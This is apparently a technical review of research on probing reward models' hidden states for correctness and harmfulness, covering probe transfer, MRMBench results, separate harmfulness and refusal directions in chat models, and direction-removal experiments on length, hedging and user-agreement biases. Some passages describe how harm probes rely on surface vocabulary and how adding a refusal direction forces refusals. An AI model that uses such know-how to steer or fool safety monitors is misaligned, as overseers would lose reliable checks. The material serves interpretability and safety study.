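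The choice of layer can reverse a probe's results. A probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and country belong together would make this mistake, because it would give a true statement like "Paris is not in Australia" a low score. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, truth became detectable only in later layers.

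The prompt also affects which directions probes find. Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before each statement and fitted new probes. For simple facts, the directions found with the question were nearly perpendicular to those found without it. Adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, with probes trained on two operations reaching an average AUROC of 0.96.

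*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also finds nearly perpendicular directions in ordinary Qwen and Llama models. Directions fitted on ARC and MMLU, which test school and specialist knowledge, had cosines below 0.16 in absolute value with a direction fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper infers that these models represent different kinds of correctness separately. A low cosine alone doesn't establish this, just as it doesn't for a probe and a reward head. The transfer tests of Poulis and colleagues are better evidence.

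The same paper reports that answers chosen by the model's own probabilities were right on 29% to 40% of TruthfulQA questions, while the fitted direction reached 72% to 81%. It attributes the difference to correctness information being lost when the model produces its output. Some of it may instead come from the labels used to fit the direction. True answers to such questions often deny a popular belief, so the direction could also be detecting denials.

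Researchers can define a correctness direction in many ways, even within one subject. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which analyses 115,367 pieces of generated reasoning, specifies each direction by the type of correctness, the token, the fitting method and the part of the model. Two studies that differ in any of these could reach different conclusions about the same model.

Several reward models, including GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, are built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Poulis and colleagues studied. Probes on these reward models will very likely have the same problems with transfer, although the exact layers and directions will probably differ because a reward model reads a question with its answer and has had further training. A probe trained on simple facts might miss a calculation error that the reward model has detected, and a probe at an early layer might respond to wording.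 A researcher who tested only one such probe could wrongly conclude that the reward model doesn't encode correctness.

The results on harder statements also suggest that the hidden state does not encode some errors, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. With a question about correctness in the prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new examples of the same kind. A reward model built on this network could score such answers inaccurately even if its scores used all the information about correctness in the hidden state. This fits with Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy in mathematics depends mostly on its base model.

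### What preference training changes

A reward model starts with whatever its base model encodes. Preference training could leave that information in place, add to it or erase it.

There is good evidence that some properties of the base language model survive reward-model training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) had open reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-token response, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The values these tokens expressed differed systematically between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and the probabilities assigned by the underlying language models showed the same pattern. Published reward models can differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own, controlling the source and amount of preference data, and the differences between base models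 remained.

That study is about values, and correctness may behave differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines truth more directly by comparing language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns them into chatbots. It finds that the truth direction stays much the same, but the refusal direction changes enough that the original one works poorly in the post-trained model. Reward training might change the last layers more, because it uses a different objective and the model no longer has to predict the next token.

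*SparseRM* (2025) examines the features of an ordinary chatbot model, Gemma-2-9b-it, before any reward training. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features. A single reward head then takes as input the features most useful for predicting preferences. For TruthfulQA, the paper links four of the top ten features to judging whether a statement is correct. One is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", which seems relevant, but another responds to concluding or summarising statements. Features like these may indicate how an answer is phrased as well as whether it is true.

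In MRMBench's table, the four reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B beat its baseline by 0.9 to 6.2 points on the two-class task and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the three-class task. These gains suggest that preference training adds information about correctness. But the baseline's two-class accuracy is below what a constant answer would probably score, so a probe could improve on that task just by labelling more answers correct, even if the hidden state held no new information about correctness. The paper also gives contradictory descriptions of the baselines, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

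Preference training is also fairly brief. Huo and colleagues trained their own reward models for one pass with batches of 256, so even 400,000 pairs gave fewer than 1,600 updates. If annotators can't recognise an error, the loss doesn't particularly favour keeping or removing a feature that detects it. Most likely, a reward model keeps much of what its base model encodes about correctness and improves mainly on errors that annotators notice. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing a model before and after reward training, using answers checked for correctness.

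## What probes find about harmfulness in reward models

Annotators can usually tell when an answer helps someone hurt another person, though they can miss an error in a calculation. Some preference datasets also label harm directly. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, each answer has a harm grade from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Training on such data should teach a reward model to give harmful answers low scores, so we would expect a smaller gap between probe and score for harmfulness than for correctness.

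The score may still track a proxy for harmlessness. The likely proxy is refusal wording, whereas for correctness it is plausibility. Many harmless answers to dangerous requests contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", so a reward model could predict many of the labels by recognising the phrase, without assessing what the rest of the answer would let someone do.

Some labels reward refusal explicitly. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, scores harmlessness from −2 to 2. Refusing a risky request and explaining why scores 1 or 2, while an ordinary safe answer to an ordinary question scores 0. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to prefer explained refusals to answers that are merely harmless. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) asks its judge separately whether the answer's content is harmful and whether the answer refuses the request.

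### MRMBench's harmlessness results

For harmlessness, Huo and colleagues trained their probes on 12,215 answers with PKU-SafeRLHF labels and tested them on 1,000 others. The two-class version separates harmless answers from harmful ones, and the three-class version adds a class for minor harm. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 87.3 |
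| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 75.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (baseline) | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (baseline) | 78.1 | 73.1 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 68.4 |

The best results for harmfulness are much stronger than those for correctness, where most probes did no better than a constant answer probably would. For harmfulness, a constant answer would probably score 54.5%, while GPM's probe scores 90.9%. That is 10.5 points above the baseline, well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. Reward training on Llama 3.1 therefore seems to make harmfulness easier to read from the last hidden state.

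The probe may rely on the question rather than the answer, though. One training example labelled harmful starts with a question about tracking another person's location, and one labelled harmless starts with a question about taking brownies to a cake drive. A probe could sort these two by their questions alone. Huo and colleagues also measured how close one reward model's hidden states were to the average states for each property. The texts closest to the harmlessness averages typically contained more harmful language, such as the question "How to make a pipe bomb?" This suggests that the hidden states reflect whether a topic is dangerous, but not necessarily whether the answer gives dangerous help.

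Results from the chatbots trained on the score are also inconclusive. GPT-4 judged their harmlessness by picking the less harmful of two responses to prompts from XSTest, a test set that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. This measure doesn't penalize refusing a safe question, so a chatbot could raise its win rate just by refusing more often.

### The reward models at 54.5%

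UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B score far below their baselines. They may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless answers during reward training, or they may encode it at earlier tokens but not at the last one. The probes may also have failed and given every answer the same label.

The numbers fit the third explanation best. A reward model built on OpenLLaMA also scores 54.5%, which suggests that the probe gave every input the same answer, as the identical results for correctness did. RM-Gemma-2B's two results, 54.5% and 45.5%, would add up to 100% if 54.5% of the test answers were harmful to some degree and the probe called everything harmful in one version and everything harmless in the other. UltraRM's two-class results for the other five properties match RM-Gemma-2B's to within 0.1 points, but each is one column out of place. They probably also come from probes that gave constant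 answers, and were entered in the wrong order.

The probe on RM-Mistral-7B is more accurate with three classes (79.3%) than with two (67.3%). Merging two of the three classes can't make a correct prediction wrong, so if both versions use the same test answers, the three-class probe would get at least 79.3% on the two-class task. In that case, the two-class probe was badly fitted and missed information that the hidden state contained. The probes were trained briefly, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005, which may be too little training for models whose hidden states contain small numbers.

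A lack of harm labels is a less likely cause. UltraRM's training data combined UltraFeedback with an equal-sized sample from three other datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences about harmlessness. The OpenLLaMA model's name, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, suggests it was trained on the same dataset. Harm comparisons may still have been a small share of UltraRM's data.

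UltraRM also started from the plain version of LLaMA-2-13B, while its baseline is the chat version, which had safety training, so the difference between 78.1% and 54.5% is not a before-and-after comparison. To find out whether UltraRM lost anything, researchers would need to train probes on both UltraRM and plain LLaMA-2-13B until the loss stops falling, and also probe UltraRM's earlier tokens.

### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

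The clearest evidence that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal comes from chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the one at the last formatting token, just before the reply.

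They averaged the model's states over harmful requests it refused and, separately, over harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last formatting token, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused. Leaving out the formatting tokens also made refusals rarer, with Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests falling from 96% to 59%.

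The difference between the two averages at the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the same calculation at the last formatting token gives a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

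To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request. The model had to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can therefore produce a refusal in one setting and an affirmative word in another, so it doesn't simply make refusals more likely.

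Chat models sometimes accept requests that their hidden states mark as harmful, though how often varies by model. The researchers classified each request by whether its hidden states across all layers were closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. Among the harmful requests that the models accepted, 94% were classified as harmful in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Over 40% of these requests were classified as harmless in the two newer models, which may have accepted some of them because they failed to recognise the harm.

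Training can also change refusal without changing this signal much. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, a model began to accept new harmful requests, but the position of those requests along the harmfulness measure hardly moved. Reward training often uses far more data, so it could have a larger effect. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already detect harmful prompts in language models before chat training, and that chat training mainly strengthens the parts of the network that produce refusals. A reward model therefore probably starts with information about harm, whether or not the model it is built on has had chat training.

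### What the same test would look for in a reward model

In a reward model, a refusal is part of the text that the model reads, not something it is about to write. Harmful content and refusal wording can therefore vary independently, as in these four answers to someone who wants to read a partner's messages in secret:

| Answer | Harmful content | Refusal wording |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | Yes |
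| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", followed by working instructions | Yes | Yes |
| A suggestion to talk to the partner about the worry behind the request | No | No |
| Working instructions alone | Yes | No |

Of the second and third answers, the suggestion would score higher than the apology with instructions if the score tracked harmfulness, and lower if it tracked refusal wording. If a harm probe on the same reward model rated the suggestion as less harmful but the apology still scored higher, the hidden state would contain a difference in harmfulness that the score does not reflect.

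Existing judge prompts can supply the harm labels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* tells its judge to ignore an answer's claims about its own safety, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tells its judge not to lower the harm mark because of a disclaimer. The refusal question in *Jev-as-a-Reward* is less suitable because it also counts deflections that contain no refusal phrase. A list of stock phrases, like the one Zhao and colleagues used to count refusals, would suit the test better.

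Harmless requests provide another check, since a refusal and a helpful answer are equally harmless. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains on such requests with the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a judge's rating that discourages refusals. The addition of the judge suggests that the Skywork score alone may not discourage unnecessary refusals enough, but it doesn't show whether the Skywork model favours them.

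### Whether harm probes read vocabulary

Harmful texts often contain distinctive words, so a probe may detect the words instead of the harm. In an informal report, Maruyama and Pace tested this at 39 points in the training of the language model Olmo 3 7B. Their probe directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near initialisation, when the network had learned almost nothing, because its hidden states still differed according to the words in the prompt. When they reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it rose again later in training.

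Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied the problem more systematically in ordinary language models. Their probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as the training data, but a simple classifier based on word counts was usually over 95% accurate too. They then replaced the harmful content in the prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they paraphrased these harmless versions. The table shows the probes' accuracy on prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions:

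| Model | Harmful originals | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, but at most 17% after paraphrasing, so they had learned the form of the harmful prompts. They had also learned the vocabulary, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

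Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. But they measured accuracy at a fixed cutoff, and a probe could flag most of the harmless versions while still ranking the harmful originals above them. Maruyama and Pace tested this ranking on the same altered prompts. AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7 near initialisation and tended to rise with training, so their directions seem to reflect some meaning as well as superficial patterns.

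The models may also encode more about harm than these probes found. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time. However, these prompts came from the original datasets, where word counts can also separate safe prompts from harmful ones, so the models may have relied partly on alarming words too.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found similar shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPM's base model. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using only ten harmful prompts per kind. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on new datasets. The words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe included "the" and "Halifax".

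GPM's probe beats its baseline's by 10.5 points, and vocabulary alone can't explain the gap because both models process the same answers. But reward training could have made alarming words or refusal phrases more prominent in the last hidden state, which would help a probe trained so briefly. MRMBench doesn't include a word-count classifier, which would show how much of the 90.9% such cues could account for.

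### Texts with matched wording

Replacing "bomb" with "bread" matches the structure of two prompts but leaves the alarming word in only one of them. A stricter test would use the same words in the safe and the harmful texts:

| Safe advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Never leave a heater next to the curtains. | Always leave a heater next to the curtains. |
| Always keep a heater away from the curtains. | Never keep a heater away from the curtains. |

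Each word appears equally often in both columns, so a classifier that adds up fixed word weights can't get both rows right. If a probe on a reward model ranked many new pairs of this kind correctly, the model's hidden state would have to encode more than vocabulary.

If a probe trained on ordinary data fails this test but one trained on other matched pairs passes, then the hidden state contains the information, and the ordinary data let the first probe rely on easier cues. If both fail, the reward model may not encode this kind of harm, at least not linearly.

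The same pairs could test the score. Adding an identical apology to both texts would keep refusal wording constant, while adding it only to the harmful text would make a preference for refusal wording favor that text. If the score ranked the pairs correctly in the first case but not the second, and the probe ranked them correctly in both, refusal wording would be outweighing harm in the score.

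## Whether the score depends on what the probe finds

When a probe predicts correctness better than the score does, the reward head may not be using correctness, or other features may outweigh it. To find out which, researchers can change the hidden state along the probe's direction and measure how the score changes.

### Removing, adding and swapping a direction

Let $v$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, so that $v \cdot h$ is the component of a state $h$ along it. There are three common ways to change that component:

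1. Remove it, which gives $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. Answers then no longer differ along $v$.
2. Add to it in graded amounts, which gives $h' = h + \alpha v$. Trying positive and negative values of $\alpha$ shows whether the score moves in opposite directions, as it should if the score depends on correctness.
3. Swap it between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer's state becomes $h'_{\text{right}} = h_{\text{right}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{wrong}} - v \cdot h_{\text{right}})\,v$, so only its component along $v$ comes from the wrong answer.

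The rest of the network then runs on the changed state and produces a new score. Swaps are easiest to interpret when the two answers differ in a single number or word, because the swapped component is then unlikely to carry differences in length or style.

Any large enough change can disturb a network, so the researcher repeats each test with random directions, moving the state by the same distance. At the last hidden state, this control is weak because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $w_r$, so it hardly moves the score. A direction fitted to shuffled labels or to an unrelated property is a stricter control.

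The head with weights (1, 3) from the two-coordinate example illustrates two possible results. It scored the plain right answer 1.6 and the polished wrong one 2.7. Removing the correctness coordinate lowers the right answer's score to 0.6, so the score depended on correctness, but plausibility outweighed it. On a closer pair, with states (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.7), the right answer leads by 2.5 to 2.1. Removing the correctness coordinate puts it behind, 1.5 to 2.1, so correctness decided that ranking.

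| Conclusion | Effect of changing the probe's direction | Ranking of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The score moves no more than with a control direction | Doesn't depend on this direction |
| Outweighed | The score rises with correctness, by more than with a control | The wrong answer still wins because of other differences |
| Used | The score rises with correctness, by more than with a control | The right answer wins, and loses some or all of its lead without this direction |

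The same head can use correctness to score one pair of responses, while plausibility outweighs correctness on another, so researchers need to report how often each happens. If the score falls as correctness rises, the head's weight on correctness has the wrong sign.

### What reward-lens measured

Nadaf applied reward-lens to two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. The data were 200 RewardBench pairs each for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and 95 for verbosity.

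One tool projects the state after each layer onto $w_r$, as if the reward head read that layer. Nadaf used it to find the depth at which the score difference between the preferred and rejected answers first reached half its final value. For correctness, this happened on average 91% of the way through the layers in Skywork and 64% in ArmoRM.

Skywork may separate right from wrong answers earlier than this. A middle layer could do so along some other direction, and later layers could then convert that separation into a difference along $w_r$. The other kinds of pair also gave 0.90 to 0.93 on Skywork, so the figure isn't specific to correctness. On ArmoRM, the depth varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.34). Nadaf also had to use the average of ArmoRM's 19 output directions as $w_r$, although the real score weights them differently for each prompt.

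Nadaf then computed a direction for each of the four properties by averaging the preferred state minus the rejected state over that property's pairs. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 on Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 on ArmoRM. Every direction includes whatever generally distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, which could raise the cosines even if the model represents correctness, helpfulness, safety and verbosity differently. For example, two directions have a cosine of 0.5 if they share one part and each has an equally long part of its own, perpendicular to the shared part and to the other direction's own part.

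A similar problem may affect Nadaf's directions for six concepts, which include confidence and hedging but not correctness. We would expect the confidence and hedging directions to be roughly opposite, but on Skywork both have positive cosines with $w_r$ (0.26 and 0.25). When Nadaf added increasing amounts of each concept direction to the state, Skywork's score rose linearly. However, Nadaf added them at the last layer, where the head's weights almost fully determine the result. The slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts, so the experiment adds little information beyond the cosine.

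#### Contributions and causal effects

Each layer adds its output to the state, so the score is the exact sum of contributions from the 32 attention blocks, the 32 feed-forward blocks, the initial embedding and a constant. Nadaf compared the size of each block's contribution with its causal effect, measured as the change in the preferred answer's score when the block's output was replaced with its output for the rejected answer. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM, so blocks with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The comparison used only three answer pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. For the correctness pair, the correlation was −0.255 on Skywork and +0.125 on ArmoRM.

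Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate when one block changes. That can't explain the result for the last feed-forward block. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, that block made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but Nadaf reports causal effects near zero for the late feed-forward blocks. Only normalisation and the head come after it, so replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly its contribution.

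The copying procedure is a more likely cause. It copies outputs position by position until the shorter text ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token, which the score comes from, keeps its original output. When the answers use different words, the procedure also replaces one word's output with another's. On Skywork's correctness pair, replacing a single attention block changed the score by as much as 15.75 points, while the scores of the two answers in a correctness pair differed by 4.5 on average. A change that large may reflect damage to the computation.

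The results support Nadaf's warning against treating contributions as causes. They don't show whether either score depends on correctness, because no test isolates a correctness direction and compares it with a control.

### Removing length and hedging from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed directions from the last hidden state of five reward models and let the existing head score the changed state. With a linear head, this is equivalent to changing the head's weights:

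$$w_r \cdot \big(h - (v \cdot h)\,v\big) = \big(w_r - (w_r \cdot v)\,v\big) \cdot h$$

In the two-coordinate example, removing plausibility changes the weights from (1, 3) to (1, 0), and both right answers then rank first. If a real reward model encodes correctness but another property outweighs it, removing that property should have a similar effect.

The length direction was the average difference between a verbose and a concise right solution to the same mathematics problem. The hedging direction was the average difference between an answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The researchers then tested how often each model preferred a right answer to a wrong one when the right answer was verbose (about 477 words, compared with 184 for the wrong one) or hedged. The table gives percentages before and after removal:

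| Reward model | Verbose right answers, GSM8K | Hedged right answers, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 56.8 → 81.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 46.3 → 73.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 55.6 → 79.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.9 → 78.2 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 46.0 → 50.5 |

In the Allen AI model, length could outweigh correctness. The model scored the right answer higher 81.2% of the time when that answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing the effect of length recovered most of the difference without retraining. The older DeBERTa model, by contrast, did well on verbose right answers because it gave long answers higher scores. It was at chance on concise ones, so removing the effect of length left no signal for ranking answers.

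Some of the gains from removing hedging may come from a new bias. After removal, the smallest Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version of the same answer 82.9% of the time, up from 2.9%. It may therefore score hedged right answers higher partly because they are hedged. The Skywork Llama model's gain is harder to explain this way. After removal, it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 47.1% of the time, which is close to neutral, but scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one 73.0% of the time.

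Removal also exposed a signal related to the model's own accuracy. Before removal, the Skywork Llama model almost always preferred the direct version of a right MMLU answer to the hedged one. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version in 65.4% of cases where it could rank the right answer first and 33.7% where it couldn't. The other models showed the same difference, though on GSM8K some still preferred direct answers when they were wrong.

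#### When removal goes too far

Fein and colleagues also attached the words "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers. They measured how well the level that a reward model preferred predicted whether it could pick the right answer. They then removed the confidence directions at different strengths, where 1 is full removal:

| Reward model | No removal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
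| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Fully removing the confidence directions more than doubled the correlation on the Qwen model but lowered it on both Llama models. These directions can therefore contain useful information as well as bias, and full removal may discard both.

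These edits did little to improve ordinary benchmark results. Removing length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing hedging left it at 70.1%. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, removing length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Length and hedging can outweigh correctness when researchers construct answers to differ in these ways, but they don't seem to cause most of the remaining errors of strong reward models. Those errors could come from other features that make an answer seem plausible, or from mistakes that the hidden state doesn't encode.

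#### Which biases lie along one direction

To test whether a property occupies a single direction, the researchers fitted a linear classifier, removed its direction and fitted another. The ranges below cover all five reward models:

| Property | AUROC before removal | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
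| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Style of particular language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreeing with a right or a wrong user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Fein and colleagues class hedging, position and length as biases that a linear edit can reduce, and style and agreement as biases that resist it. The table only partly supports this division, since removing one direction also brings style close to chance. The more important difference may be that a single direction captures style and agreement less well than it captures the other three.

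The attempt to remove agreement with users gives better evidence. The reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing an agreement direction reduced this harmful agreement on some datasets, but it also reduced helpful agreement, in which the model accepts a right suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the Skywork Llama model's harmful agreement fell from 30.5% to 17.7%, and its helpful agreement fell from 35.9% to 16.0%. On multiple-choice mathematics, removing the direction raised the Allen AI model's harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

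The last row of the table is close to a correctness probe, because both groups of answers agree with the user and differ in whether the user is right. An AUROC of at most 0.77 suggests that the last hidden state separates them poorly. If so, better weights in the head would reduce this bias only a little. But the classifier compares answers across questions, and it might better separate answers to the same question.

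Fein and colleagues didn't compare their edits with edits along random directions. A random direction probably wouldn't produce the largest changes, but it might produce small ones, such as the 2-point gain for the Skywork Llama model on verbose answers.

### Correctness directions in models that write answers

No published study appears to have removed, added or swapped a correctness direction in a reward model and compared the result with that of doing the same to a random direction. Researchers have run such experiments on models that write answers.

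In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models for code. These models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, so they can revise a program before finishing it. The researchers averaged the hidden states of passing programs and of failing programs separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a correctness direction. At the best layer, this direction ranked passing above failing attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model.

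The direction also detected small errors. In DiffuCoder-7B, its AUROC was 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of programs with a single small edit, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, which surface style alone is unlikely to explain. But on DiffuCoder's own attempts, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple confidence measure from the model's output scored 0.838, so reading the hidden state gave almost no improvement.

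Adding the direction while DiffuCoder wrote programs did not improve them:

| Intervention | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random directions, average of ten | 0.429 |
| Towards passing | 0.388 |
| Towards failing | 0.298 |

In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without intervention, 14 when pushed towards passing and 5 when pushed towards failing. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general pass-or-fail signal is too coarse to repair a program. One program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm, but the same direction marks both as failing.

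*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* found a similar failure in a 3-million-parameter model it trained on an arithmetic puzzle. By the end of the model's reasoning, probes predicted whether its final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, but none of three methods for finding a direction consistently improved its answers. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and the most elaborate, trained by reinforcement learning, did no better on 12 held-out tasks than a random direction of the same size.

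*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushing a model along a refusal direction controlled whether it began to refuse. Pushing it along a correctness direction had a similar effect whichever way the push went, and the effect depended mainly on the size of the push, as we would expect from a general disturbance. According to the paper, the two directions differ because a model can always begin a refusal but can't give a correct answer without knowing the relevant fact.

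This explanation limits what the experiments imply for reward models. A model that writes code has to fix an error after detecting it, while a reward model only has to lower the score. A correctness direction could therefore have a large effect on a reward model's score even if it doesn't improve generated answers.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

Removing a correctness direction from a reward model's middle layer may leave the score unchanged even if the score depends on correctness, because the network may store the same information twice. If two directions both hold 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a later layer passes on the larger value, removing either direction alone has no effect, but removing both does. No later layer can compensate for a removal at the last hidden state, but the head may still read correctness from another direction. In the smallest Skywork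 model, length seems to be stored in more than one direction, since a new classifier for length still had an AUROC of 0.77 after the first direction was removed.

An edit can also produce a state unlike any that normally occurs in the model. Later layers may then not respond to the edit, or respond in a way unrelated to correctness, so both a null result and a large effect can mislead. Nadaf's library flags an edited state if its Mahalanobis distance from the average normal state is over 2. This distance is adjusted for how much the states usually vary. With 4,096 coordinates, however, a normal state would typically be at a distance of about 64, so this cutoff would flag nearly every state.

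Editing the text avoids unnatural hidden states. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answer of a mathematics solution from right to wrong or wrong to right, and checks whether the reward changes as expected. It uses 100 preference pairs per dataset for each kind of edit. A new final answer can contradict the working, so the reward may be responding to inconsistency rather than correctness. Changing the working to match would help separate the two. If the original and edited solutions also have the same number of tokens, researchers can swap hidden states between matching positions, which avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's experiment.

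The probe itself can also cause a null result. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted directions for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an ordinary language model. They swapped each direction's component between two people and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. With no intervention, the squared error was 13.7:

| How they fitted the direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after the swap |
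|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Directly for its effect on the output | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that read birth years best on the fitting data had no useful effect on the output. To explain this, Emneby and colleagues derive the weight that a regression gives to each of the perpendicular directions along which the states vary:

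$$w_i = \frac{\text{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\text{cov}_i$ is the covariance between that direction and the target, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the states along that direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Without a penalty, a direction with very little variation can get a huge weight from a small chance correlation. The probe then points mostly along directions that the network hardly uses, and changing the states along them does little.

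Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best results after intervention. This is harder with a reward model, because nobody knows in advance how far the score should move when correctness changes. Choosing whichever penalty moves the score most would just recover $w_r$. Instead, researchers could fit directions for correctness and hedging with the same method and penalty. If a change along the hedging direction moved the score but an equally large change along the correctness direction did not, the null result would be less likely to be due to a faulty method.

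## Selecting answers and training policies with internal signals

Developers can use a probe without first settling whether the score depends on the same information. They can rank candidate answers by the probe's output instead of the score, or use the probe while training a language model, which the literature on reinforcement learning calls the policy. The probe can read hidden states from three places:

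- a frozen reward model
- another frozen language model, which may be the one that wrote the answers
- the policy itself, while training changes its weights

A policy can affect a frozen model's hidden states only by writing different text. Its own hidden states can also change because each training step alters its weights. The same answer can then produce different hidden states before and after a step, and a probe fitted earlier may make wrong predictions from them.

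### Ranking answers by the generator's hidden states

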